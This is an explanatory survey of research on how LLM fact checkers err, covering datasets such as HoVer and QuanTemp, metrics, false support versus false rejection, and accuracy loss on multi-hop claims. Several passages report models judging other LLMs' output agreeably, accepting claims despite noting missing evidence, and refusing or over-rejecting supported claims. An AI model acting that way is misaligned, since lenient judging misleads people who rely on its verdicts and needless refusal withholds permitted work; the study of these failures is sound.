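# How LLM fact checkers fail on multi-hop and numerical claims

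## What does an LLM fact checker do, and how are its errors counted?

An LLM fact checker, also called a claim verifier, is a large language model (LLM), or a system built on one, that compares a claim with evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted or not settled by that evidence. Interest in these tools began in journalism, where human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of misleading claims. Developers now also use them to catch statements in other LLMs' output that the source documents do not support. Researchers have reported three main weaknesses. Checkers label some refuted claims as supported, become less accurate as a claim needs more linked facts, and make errors with numbers, calculations and tables.

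A figure for any of these is hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the checker had, which labels it could choose from, and how the researchers counted its mistakes.

### From claim to verdict

The standard procedure goes back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which released 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia and a simple system for checking them. The system ranks Wikipedia pages by the distinctive words they share with the claim, picks the sentences on those pages most similar to the claim, and passes the claim and sentences to a classifier that outputs a verdict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design as having two stages. A retriever returns the most relevant documents from a collection, and a verifier predicts a label from the claim and those documents. In an LLM fact checker,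 the verifier is usually an LLM whose prompt contains the claim, the evidence and the permitted labels. Some newer systems alternate between the stages. In FIRE, which Usmanova and colleagues cite, the verifier's confidence determines whether the system searches again.

Search is difficult because a claim often lacks the words that would lead to the evidence. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The sentence that refutes it calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

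To keep search errors out of the result, researchers often give the checker gold evidence, meaning passages that the dataset's makers picked as the right ones. In an open-book test, the system has to find its own evidence. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023) reports results in both settings. *CRAVE* (2025) does too, because gold evidence isn't available in advance when checking a real claim. If the search misses a needed page and the verifier answers that there is not enough information, the answer is marked wrong even though the verifier read its evidence correctly. This is one reason scores tend to be lower with retrieved evidence.

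A multi-hop claim, one of three kinds that recur in the experiments, joins several linked facts, usually from separate documents. Each fact is a hop. In *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) count one hop for each document needed to check a claim. One of their two-hop claims is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. One page gives the car's model year and another gives the car Carpentier drives. The three-hop version replaces his name with a reference to the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, so the checker needs a third page to identify him.

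*QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) includes the numerical claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican tax plan. The evidence contains almost exactly these figures, but the increase applies to only 8 million households, about 6.5 percent of the nearly 122 million in the bottom three fifths, and the verdict is false. A checker that only matched numbers would find both figures and accept the claim.

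To check a claim against a table, the checker must find the right cells before it can reason about them. *SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) includes a claim about how far "A's productivity" lies above random chance. The checker has to learn from the caption that the column headed "Prod." holds productivity, look up the value (57.5%), know that random chance means 50% here, and subtract to get 7.5 points. This example is fairly ordinary, since the 100 claims whose reasoning Lu and colleagues mapped took 4.76 steps on average and 11 at most.

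### What the verdicts mean

Most datasets start from three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information (NEI). Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the selected sentences alone. A claim counts as supported if the sentences give strong reason to believe it, refuted if they give stronger reason to believe it is false, and NEI if nothing in Wikipedia settles it.

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) labels a claim supported only if there is evidence for every part of it, and refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. It has no "mostly supported" label. If three facts in a four-fact claim check out and the fourth is wrong, the claim is refuted. If the fourth is missing from the evidence, the claim is labeled NEI (not enough information).

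The line between refuted and NEI is less firm. For example, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" might be checked against a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues label this claim NEI because the sentence does not rule out dual citizenship. Aly and colleagues label it refuted because they reason that someone who read the evidence would feel misled by the claim. A checker that answers "refuted" is therefore right on one dataset and wrong on the other.

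Refuted claims are even harder to distinguish from NEI claims when the claims are longer. Jiang and colleagues collected all three labels for HoVer, then merged refuted and NEI into one class, "not supported". Their example is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director. The evidence is a sentence in which the English director Christopher Nolan directs *The Dark Knight* in 2010 (the film came out in 2008). "American" conflicts with "English", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American director, so they label the claim NEI. Trained annotators could not make this distinction consistently. In a check of 100 claims, only 63% of a second annotator's labels matched the majority label, compared with 90% after the merger. Jiang and colleagues also say that their main interest was retrieval, for which the distinction matters less.

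The released HoVer dataset therefore has no refuted class. An experiment on it can measure how often a checker labels a not-supported claim as supported, but not how many of those claims the evidence contradicts. Later papers tend to obscure this by renaming the class. *ClaimPKG* (2025) lists HoVer's development set as 2,000 "Support" and 2,000 "Refute" claims. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) also use "refutes" in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, though they state that it covers claims lacking sufficient evidence. In results on HoVer, "refuted" claims are those that the evidence either refutes or fails to establish.

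### Counting errors

False support is labelling a claim as supported when the evidence refutes it (the stronger form) or neither supports nor refutes it (the weaker form). The reverse error, labelling a supported claim as refuted or NEI, is false rejection.

The table below shows invented verdicts from two checkers, A and B, on the same 200 claims. The true labels are 100 supported, 60 refuted and 40 NEI. This kind of table, with true labels down the side and verdicts across the top, is called a confusion matrix.

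| True label | A: supported | A: refuted | A: NEI | B: supported | B: refuted | B: NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (100) | 90 | 4 | 6 | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Refuted (60) | 12 | 42 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 6 |
| NEI (40) | 18 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 30 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true label. For A that is (90 + 42 + 18) / 200, or 75%.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's precision is the share of claims given that label that were labeled correctly, and its recall is the share of claims that should get the label and do. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Checker A labels 120 claims "supported" and is right on 90 of them, so its precision is 0.75. Those 90 are out of 100 claims that are actually supported, so its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.818. The same calculation gives 0.764 for refuted and 0.514 for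 NEI. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.699, and the 40 NEI claims count as much as the 100 supported ones because each label has equal weight.

Two further measures keep the directions of error apart. The acceptance rate of true claims, q1, is the share of truly supported claims that the checker labels supported: 90 of 100 for A. The rejection rate of false claims, q0, is the share of the remaining claims that it declines to label supported, here 70 of 100. The false-support rate is 1 − q0 and the false-rejection rate is 1 − q1. (The false-support rate is not the share of "supported" verdicts that are wrong. That share is 30 of 120 for A, and it depends on the mix of claims.)

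| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, three labels | 75% | 75% |
| Macro-F1, three labels | 0.699 | 0.737 |
| q1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| q0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False-support rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy, refuted and NEI merged | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1, refuted and NEI merged | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The two checkers have the same accuracy, but Checker A accepts three times as many bad claims as B, and B rejects three times as many good claims as A. Their macro-F1 is also identical when the labels are merged as in HoVer. *MiniCheck* (2024) scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the mean of q1 and q0, which is 0.80 for both. A user would need to see q1 and q0 separately, or the matrix itself, to know which checker to avoid.

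Merging refuted and NEI also raises both checkers' accuracy by five points, even though their behaviour is unchanged, because ten mix-ups between the two labels stop counting as errors. It also hides how often each type of claim is wrongly labelled as supported. Checker A makes this error on 20% of the refuted claims (12 of 60) and 45% of the NEI claims (18 of 40), but the merged data would show only the combined rate of 30%. Reporting 30% as the rate for refuted claims would overstate the more serious error by half.

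Some benchmarks also check the evidence. Thorne and colleagues' stricter score counts a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the system also returns a correct set of evidence sentences, so it measures search and judgement together.

### The datasets

Eight datasets supply most of the evidence on these failures. In several of them, people wrote the claims for the purpose.

HoVer has 26,171 claims. Crowd workers rewrote question-and-answer pairs as two-hop claims, then replaced names with descriptions from other Wikipedia pages to make claims of up to four hops. In the training set, 72% of the two-hop claims are supported but only 41% of the four-hop ones are, so a model trained on it could learn to use length as a hint about the label. The development set, which many papers use for testing, has nearly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims at every hop count.

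*EX-FEVER* (2023) keeps the three labels and criticises HoVer's two-label scheme as an oversimplification. Annotators wrote a supported claim from two or three linked Wikipedia pages, then altered it to make a refuted one, for instance by swapping a name or reversing a comparison. For the two-hop NEI claims, they wrote something unrelated to the evidence. This is a cruder kind of missing information than a claim with one fact absent.

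The claims in FEVEROUS are split roughly equally between those that need evidence from Wikipedia sentences, from table cells, and from both. Experiments on text alone often use FEVEROUS-S, a subset of 2,962 claims that need only sentences.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. Annotators wrote claims that one version of the revised sentence supports and the other refutes or leaves open. Many of the revisions change a quantity. For example, the old version of one sentence (4.7 million) supports the claim that Prius sales were below 5 million, and the new version (5.264 million) refutes it. Another third of the pairs use edits that annotators made up.

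AVeriTeC and QuanTemp instead use real claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) gathered claims from 50 organisations and had annotators rewrite each investigation as questions with answers from the web. They added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which covers claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Systems can search the live web or, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes, a store of roughly 1,000 articles per claim. The original dataset has 4,568 claims, but versions differ in size, and Usmanova and colleagues count 5,783.

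The claims in QuanTemp come from 45 organisations and contain quantities or dates. The dataset's labels are true, false and conflicting, so a checker cannot answer that the evidence is insufficient.

SciTab pairs claims with tables from computer science papers. The supported claims are the papers' own sentences about their tables. An older language model, InstructGPT, drafted refuted versions of these claims, changing as few words as possible. It also drafted candidate "not enough information" (NEI) claims, and computer science students checked its drafts.

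The MiniCheck paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools ten earlier datasets. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, adds an eleventh, RAGTruth. Nearly all the benchmark's claims are sentences that language models produced in ordinary use, and humans labeled them supported or unsupported. Partly supported claims count as unsupported and contradictions are rare, so false support here mostly means accepting something the document does not establish. The datasets do not require a checker to combine evidence from several documents, so they are a poor test of multi-hop claims.

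| Dataset | Size | Labels and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 26,171 claims | Supported 57%, not supported 43% (development set 50/50) |
| EX-FEVER | 61,265 claims | Supported, refuted, NEI: a third each |
| FEVEROUS | 87,026 claims | Supported 56%, refuted 39%, NEI 5% |
| VitaminC | 488,904 claim–evidence pairs | Test set: supported 50%, refuted 37%, NEI 13% |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 claims | Test set: supported 25.5%, refuted 62%, conflicting 6.3%, NEI 6.2% |
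| QuanTemp | 15,514 claims | True 19%, false 58%, conflicting 23% |
| SciTab | 1,225 claims | Supported 37%, refuted 34%, NEI 29% |
| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 test claims (ten-dataset version) | Unsupported share from 10% to 77%, by component dataset |

These shares affect what a score means. A program that answered "refuted" to every claim in AVeriTeC's test set would reach 62% accuracy without reading any evidence. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.19, because three of the four labels would score zero. Usmanova and colleagues warn that on unbalanced data the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for the same model, so accuracy in one paper cannot be compared directly with macro-F1 in another.

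## Do checkers accept false claims more often than they reject true ones, and why?

Some checkers accept false claims more often than they reject true ones, others do the opposite, and for at least one model the more common error changes with the documents it is given. The comparison requires both the false-support rate and the false-rejection rate, which few papers report together. However, many papers report raw counts or the share of each label that the checker got right, and readers can calculate both rates from these.

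### Three small models on the same scientific claims

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with the same claims, evidence and prompt (7B means 7 billion parameters, a rough measure of size). The 2,035 claims came from two scientific datasets, SciFact and CliniFact. For each claim, the models saw the five sentences of the source text that a search step ranked highest, and chose between "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence".

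Mistral labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported, Llama 3.1 labelled 32 and Qwen3 only 2. Mistral also accepted 179 of the 1,025 claims that the evidence does not settle, compared with 65 for Llama 3.1 and 35 for Qwen3. Mistral was the most accurate on the 858 supported claims, labelling 82% correctly, compared with 74% for Llama 3.1 and 63% for Qwen3. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the supported claims, about a third, and Llama 3.1 for 206.

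Qwen3 almost never supports a contradicted claim, but it fails to support more than a third of the claims it should. Mistral wrongly supports claims about as often as it wrongly withholds support, when its two kinds of false support are counted together. These differences are hard to see in overall accuracy, which is 81% for both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and 77% for Mistral.

The prompt told the models to answer "support" only when the evidence clearly supports the claim, which favours caution. Some rejections may also result from search errors. On a development set from SciFact, the five retrieved sentences included at least one annotated evidence sentence for 94% of claims. Search errors can't explain the gaps between the models, since all three read the same sentences.

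Mistral wrongly labeled 37.5% of contradicted claims as supported, compared with 17.5% of unsettled ones. This difference may come from the datasets, because every contradicted claim is from SciFact and every unsettled one is from CliniFact. All three models were also compressed versions, and Qwen3 ran with its step-by-step thinking turned off.

### Where false support dominates

Based on earlier work, Bordea (2025) expected LLM fact checkers to lean towards answering "true". Bordea's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs*, tested four open models small enough to run on one personal computer: LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (8.5 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Phi (3 billion). LLaMA2, Gemma and Mistral stored each parameter in four bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

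On 150 claims from HoVer, Gemma was about half as accurate on not-supported claims as on supported ones. LLaMA2 was also weak on not-supported claims. Mistral got roughly 60 to 70% right with little difference between the labels, and Phi averaged 40 to 50%. Only 68 of the 150 claims were not supported, so a measured accuracy of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Gemma's gap is probably not due to chance, but the sample is too small to establish smaller differences. HoVer also merges refuted claims with not-enough-information (NEI) claims, so we can't tell which kind Gemma was accepting.

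Larger commercial models can be much more biased toward one verdict. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) checked statements that LLMs had written about very long sources. One dataset has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and the other has 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. Each claim is labeled "fully supported" or "not fully supported", and the second label covers claims that the source contradicts, only hints at, or never mentions.

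When GPT-4.1 Mini received a whole book along with a claim, it accepted 98.7% of the supported claims but rejected only 17.7% of the unsupported ones. On the news articles, it accepted 93.8% and rejected 29.1%. It may have been slightly stricter there because the articles did not all fit into its input. Each run left out about a fifth of them, and missing evidence gives a checker more reason to judge a claim unsupported.

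With the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward accepting claims about the books and rejecting claims about the news articles. On the books, it accepted 90.3% of supported claims and rejected 31.2% of unsupported ones. On the news articles, it accepted 45.1% of supported claims and rejected 70.1% of unsupported ones. Any description of the model as lenient or strict should therefore name the documents it was tested on.

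### Where false rejection dominates

The direction of the bias also changed in Bordea's thesis. On 350 numerical claims from QuanTemp, most of the models did better on false claims than on true ones, and Gemma's accuracy on the false ones was high. Bordea suggests that the evidence for a real-world claim often leaves out part of the context, and that the models call a claim false when the evidence does not fully confirm it. Scores were lowest on the claims that QuanTemp labels "conflicting", where Gemma scored under 30%. However, the labelling prompt in the appendix offers only "supported" and "not supported", so the models may have had no way to answer "conflicting".

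*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at false rejections. Its system checks statements in peer reviews against the paper under review. One test set instead contains 500 statements taken from the papers themselves, so all of them are supported. Given retrieved passages as evidence, five models (o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) accepted between 74% and 90% of these statements, depending on the model and the search method.

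They then read 150 of the wrong verdicts, 30 from each model. In 83 of these, the model had the right passage but did not label the claim fully supported, because the passage did not restate some fine detail such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. In another 54, the search had missed the supporting passage. The remaining 13 were malformed outputs that the software could not read as a label. Each model contributed 30 errors regardless of how many it made, so the 55% share for strictness (83 of 150) applies only to the sample.

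When given the exact supporting paragraph instead of search results, o4-mini accepted 98.8% of the statements and GPT-5-mini accepted 95.8%. Qwen3-8B accepted 87.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 86.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 81.6%. At least for the two OpenAI models, some of the apparent strictness may have been due to search results that lacked part of the detail.

A test set made only of supported claims can't show how often a model accepts unsupported ones, and a model scores higher on it by answering "supported" more often. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-7B, which slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on such a set (85.2% against 83.1%, averaged over search methods). When the test used real reviewers' claims, all four of the benchmark's labels and the whole paper as evidence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17% and GPT-5-mini scored 38%.

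A larger model was also strict about numbers. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B often labelled a claim false if it involved any rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. Rounding also explained most of the "false" verdicts from a large Qwen3 model. The researchers had deliberately allowed rounding in the generated claims to make them sound natural.

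### When the checker gives no verdict

A model can be much more accurate on true claims than on false ones and still accept few false ones. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with built-in errors. They extracted 697 claims from the stories, 165 true and 532 false, and asked GPT-4o to check them without any evidence. Counting only verdicts with sound reasoning, it judged 87% of the true claims correctly but only 38% of the false ones.

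Most of that gap comes from missing verdicts. GPT-4o gave no assessment for 297 of the false claims and called only 29 true. It failed to accept 22 of the true claims, 18 of them because it gave no assessment. Its false support rate was 5% and its false rejection rate was 13%, so it leaned slightly towards rejection.

When Yao and colleagues added web search results, the accuracy gap nearly disappeared (67% on true claims, 70% on false ones), but both error rates rose, with GPT-4o calling 68 false claims true and 24 true claims false. The model gave definite verdicts more often, and Yao and colleagues trace 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. It sometimes gave a verdict even when the search returned nothing, and they suspect that the empty list of results in the prompt led it to guess that the claim was false.

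Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar reluctance without evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked it for verdicts on 500 AVeriTeC claims from memory, and it answered "not enough evidence" for 235. With a search system attached, it gave that answer for 12. These counts don't measure how often the caution was misplaced.

The table below puts the figures from these experiments on the same scale. A missing verdict counts as declining to support the claim. For the book and news-archive rows, Metropolitansky and Larson excluded the claims that a method judged inconclusive.

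| Checker | Claims and evidence | False-support rate | False-rejection rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Scientific claims, five retrieved sentences | 20% | 18% | Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 8% | 26% | Same |
| Qwen3 8B | Same | 3% | 37% | Same |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Book summaries, whole book | 82% | 1% | Metropolitansky and Larson |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | News archive, about 80% of the articles | 71% | 6% | Same |
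| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Book summaries, whole book | 69% | 10% | Same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | News archive, all articles | 30% | 55% | Same |
| GPT-4o | Book summaries, retrieved passages | 30% | 17% | Same |
| GPT-4o | News archive, retrieved passages | 43% | 10% | Same |
| GPT-4o | Generated news stories, no evidence | 5% | 13% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Generated news stories, web search results | 13% | 32% | Same |

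### How a checker comes to accept too much

The simplest reason a checker might accept a false claim is that the evidence repeats most of the claim's words, and the checker treats the repetition as support without checking that the sentences mean the same thing. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that this was ClaimTrace's most common error on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. ClaimTrace is a small, one-billion-parameter checker that they trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In one example, it accepted a claim about how the football manager Roberto Martinez felt about a refereeing decision. The document used similar phrases but did not support the claim.

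Models can also overlook a small addition to a claim. Bordea took a supported HoVer claim that the ship MV Bessel ran aground at the Mediterranean's second-largest island in 1972 and added that this happened in summer. The evidence did not mention a season, yet the models still labeled the claim supported. Similarly, in QuanTemp, most of them treated even a slight overlap between the claim's period and the evidence's as confirmation. When models wrongly support a claim after a number is changed or when a hop is missing, the pattern is the same, because most of the claim matches the evidence and one part does not.

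Sometimes the model mentions the discrepancy and accepts the claim anyway. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 GPT-4o errors on each of their datasets, half of them false support and half false rejection. One claim was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the evidence did not explicitly mention NATO as an organisation supplying weapons, but it labelled the whole claim fully supported because the evidence showed member states doing so. Better search would not have prevented this error, since the model had already written down what was missing.

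The two main causes of false support in the review were overlooking part of a claim in this way and drawing an inference that the text does not justify. In an example of the second, a claim said that Charlie, a character in a novel, was eager to reunite with her husband Harry. GPT-4o wrote that the evidence did not call Harry her husband, but inferred it from her excitement about the reunion.

A checker can also use outside knowledge to fill a gap in the evidence. One claim said NVIDIA works with other tech giants, and the evidence showed partnerships with Google Cloud and Oracle but didn't call either company a tech giant. GPT-4o supplied that description itself and accepted the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson count this as an error because they test only whether the source establishes the claim. Few readers would call the claim false, though, so a false-support rate from this kind of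 test can include true claims.

### How a checker comes to reject too much

Overstrict checkers require the evidence to restate every detail. In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini did not certify a claim that quoted an exact score of 44.91%, although the claim came from the paper itself. It also downgraded a claim about methods for compressing a model's stored data to "partially supported" because it treated the list of five test settings as incomplete. Similarly, ClaimTrace rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not give the number of genomes, even though it discussed the project's findings on rare and common genetic variants.

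Two expressions can also be equivalent without sharing any words or figures. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate this with the claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a verifier with seven billion parameters, labels the claim unsupported, while the much smaller ClaimTrace correctly labels it supported.

However, ClaimTrace's written reasoning is partly wrong. It first states that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F, then that 100°C equals 212°F, and bases its verdict on the second statement. This shows that a verifier can get a simple unit conversion wrong, but one example can't show how often that happens. A correct verdict can also come with an incorrect explanation, which matters to users who plan to check the label by reading the reasoning.

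Other false rejections begin when the system selects evidence. One claim in *VeriTrail* was that Nike's apparel units in North America had fallen by high single digits. GPT-4o selected the line reporting the fall but left out the heading "NORTH AMERICA" several lines above it. At the verdict step, it could not tell which region the line described, so it did not mark the claim as supported. GPT-4o also wrongly rejected a claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women, because the links between them are subtle and far apart in the text.

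A checker may also call a claim false because the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests the factual knowledge LLMs can write out as encyclopedia entries, uses a prompt that explicitly requires the verdict "insufficient" in such cases, never "refuted". Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge confuses the two verdicts and inflates the share of claims it calls false. If the search missed the right page, this mistake makes a true claim look false rather than unproven.

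The mix of mechanisms changes with the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted ClaimTrace's errors on general, scientific and mathematical claims, with these results for the most common types:

| Test claims | Main error types |
|---|---|
| General (LLM-AggreFact) | Word overlap taken as support: 5.3% of all examples; failure to combine sentences: 4.6% of all examples |
| Scientific (SciFact) | Overcaution: 41.4% of errors; confusion over negation or time: 32.8% of errors |
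| Mathematical (from the GSM8K word problems) | Failed arithmetic: 43.2% of errors; overcaution: 25.0%; failure to combine sentences: 22.7% |

The general row gives shares of all examples, while the other two rows give shares of errors, so the percentages are not comparable across the table. Rao and Callison-Burch trained ClaimTrace on reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote for LLM-AggreFact examples, so its overcaution on science may partly reflect unfamiliar material. They also note that a larger model might show different errors.

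### LLM judges of programming feedback

LLMs lean towards acceptance much more uniformly when they judge other LLMs' work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models assess LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had marked each comment from six of the feedback-writing LLMs as valid or invalid. Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

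Accuracy can be high despite this problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that recognises 96% of valid comments but misses three-quarters of invalid ones is still right 91% of the time (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25). The same arithmetic applies to a fact checker that reads mostly true claims.

Voting may work poorly for a similar reason. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because models that lean toward accepting comments tend to outvote the few that object. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9% and still kept 95.5% of the valid comments. Voting would probably also miss many false claims when fact checkers share this bias.

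The error rates that Jain and colleagues measured do not transfer to fact checking. They studied only how models judge comments on student programs, and left other domains to future work. A model doing that task has to work out what the code does, what the student intended and whether the proposed fix would work, with no passage that states the answer. A fact checker with good evidence can compare the claim with such a passage, and it can usually answer NEI (not enough information) when unsure. On scientific claims, Qwen3 had 3% false support and 37% false rejection, close to the reverse of the pattern Jain and colleagues found.

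### What pushes the errors one way or the other

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of a system and kept the same model. Metropolitansky and Larson changed the prompt. With their usual prompt, the model should accept a claim only if the source strongly implies all of it. On part of each dataset, they used a simpler prompt that asked the model whether the statement was true or false given the context. With the simpler prompt, their own system caught fewer of the claims that were not fully supported (56% instead of 81% on the books, and 43% instead of 90% on the news). It also accepted more of the supported claims (85% instead of 77% on the books, and 94% instead of 81% on the news). However, GPT-4.1 Mini, reading whole books, caught slightly more unsupported claims with the simpler prompt (28% against 22%).

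The rule for when to stop checking matters as much. The system traces a claim back through intermediate summaries towards the original text and checks it again at each stage. If it stops at the first "not fully supported" verdict, it wrongly rejects 17% of supported book claims and wrongly accepts about 14% of the others. If it waits for three such verdicts in a row, it wrongly rejects 4% and wrongly accepts 29%. On the news archive, the same change lowers wrongful rejections from 24% to 3% and raises wrongful acceptances from 10% to 44%.

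Requiring two checkers to agree can make them accept fewer true claims. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues paired each LLM with an older type of classifier and answered "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. This made "supported" verdicts somewhat more reliable for Mistral and Llama 3.1, but not for Qwen3, which went from accepting 63% of supported claims to 49%. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts and overrode 133 correct ones. The classifier was only 37% accurate on its own, so a more accurate one would presumably override fewer correct verdicts.

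A model can also lean toward one verdict when its reasoning is faulty. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in the words of its answer in any order. Devasier had it write justifications for wrong verdicts on AVeriTeC claims, then hid the verdicts and had the model choose again with those justifications in place. It still got 73.4% of the refuted claims right, but only 17.2% of the supported ones. Because the test supplies flawed reasoning, it shows which way LLaDA-8B tends to lean in that situation but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

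Bakke and Heggelund tested a system in which Llama 3.1 writes an imagined fact-check of the claim, which the system then uses to search for real documents. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked for a supporting passage, but for only 2 when asked for a refuting one, a difference that could favour refutation. However, the choice of prompt had little effect on the verdicts, even though it changed roughly half of the retrieved documents. The share of claims labelled supported rose by only four points with the supporting prompt and barely moved with the others.

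The experiments do not show that checkers generally accept false claims more often than they reject true ones. Loose prompts and rules that forgive a failed check shift errors towards accepting false claims, while requiring clear or repeated confirmation shifts them towards rejecting true ones. The evidence for these effects is fairly strong because the researchers changed one thing at a time. The apparent effects of document length and subject matter are less certain because the evidence comes mostly from comparing datasets that also differ in other ways. The newest models tested are compact ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear which error the strongest models of late 2026 make more often.

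## How far does accuracy fall as a claim needs more linked facts?

On HoVer claims with gold evidence, GPT-4o-mini scores about 8 points lower at four hops than at two, and Qwen3 about 16 points lower. Neither is a frontier model. In one small question-answering test, newer models' scores fell by 14 to 45 points between two and five hops, even though they had only the relevant documents to search. However, a study that put the necessary passages in the prompt found little decline.

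### What a chain of hops should cost

Suppose a checker gets each hop right with probability p, and success on one hop has no effect on the others. It then gets all k hops of a claim right with probability p^k. If at least one hop fails, a checker with two labels to choose from still picks the right one about half the time. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = p^k + (1 − p^k) / 2

With p = 0.9, the checker gets every hop right on 81% of two-hop claims and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.81 + 0.19/2 = 0.905. On four-hop claims, it gets every hop right 65.6% of the time, and its accuracy is 0.656 + 0.344/2 = 0.828. From two hops to four, the share of claims that the checker works out falls by about 15 points, but accuracy falls by less than 8 because half of the guesses are correct.

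If half the claims are true, the way a checker guesses after a broken chain changes the kind of errors it makes but not its accuracy. In the four-hop example, a checker that guesses evenly has false-support and false-rejection rates of 17% each. One that defaults to "supported" has a false-support rate of 34% and no false rejections, and one that defaults to "not supported" has the reverse. A small fall in accuracy can therefore accompany a large rise in one kind of error.

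The formula's independence assumption is strong. If a checker misidentifies the racing driver in the first hop of a claim, it will probably also get the driver's car wrong. When errors cluster like this, the checker gets fewer claims wrong than the formula predicts. It also doesn't always need every hop to refute a false claim, since one contradicted detail is enough. But accuracy will fall faster than the formula predicts if each hop in a long claim is harder than a hop in a short one.

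### Scores by hop with gold evidence

In *ReflectFact*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the 4,000 claims of HoVer's development set and on 4,071 claims from EX-FEVER. They removed EX-FEVER's "not enough information" claims so that both datasets had two labels. Each model received the claim and its gold evidence and gave a verdict without first splitting the claim into parts. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

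| Model | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| FLAN-T5 | 64.2 | 56.4 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 73.9 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 61.8 |

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and FLAN-T5 is a three-billion-parameter model from 2022. DeBERTaV3-NLI is a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, not a prompted LLM. It trails GPT-4o-mini by 3 points at two hops and by 17 points at four hops, where it is close to guessing. A test made only of two-hop claims would make these two models look nearly equal.

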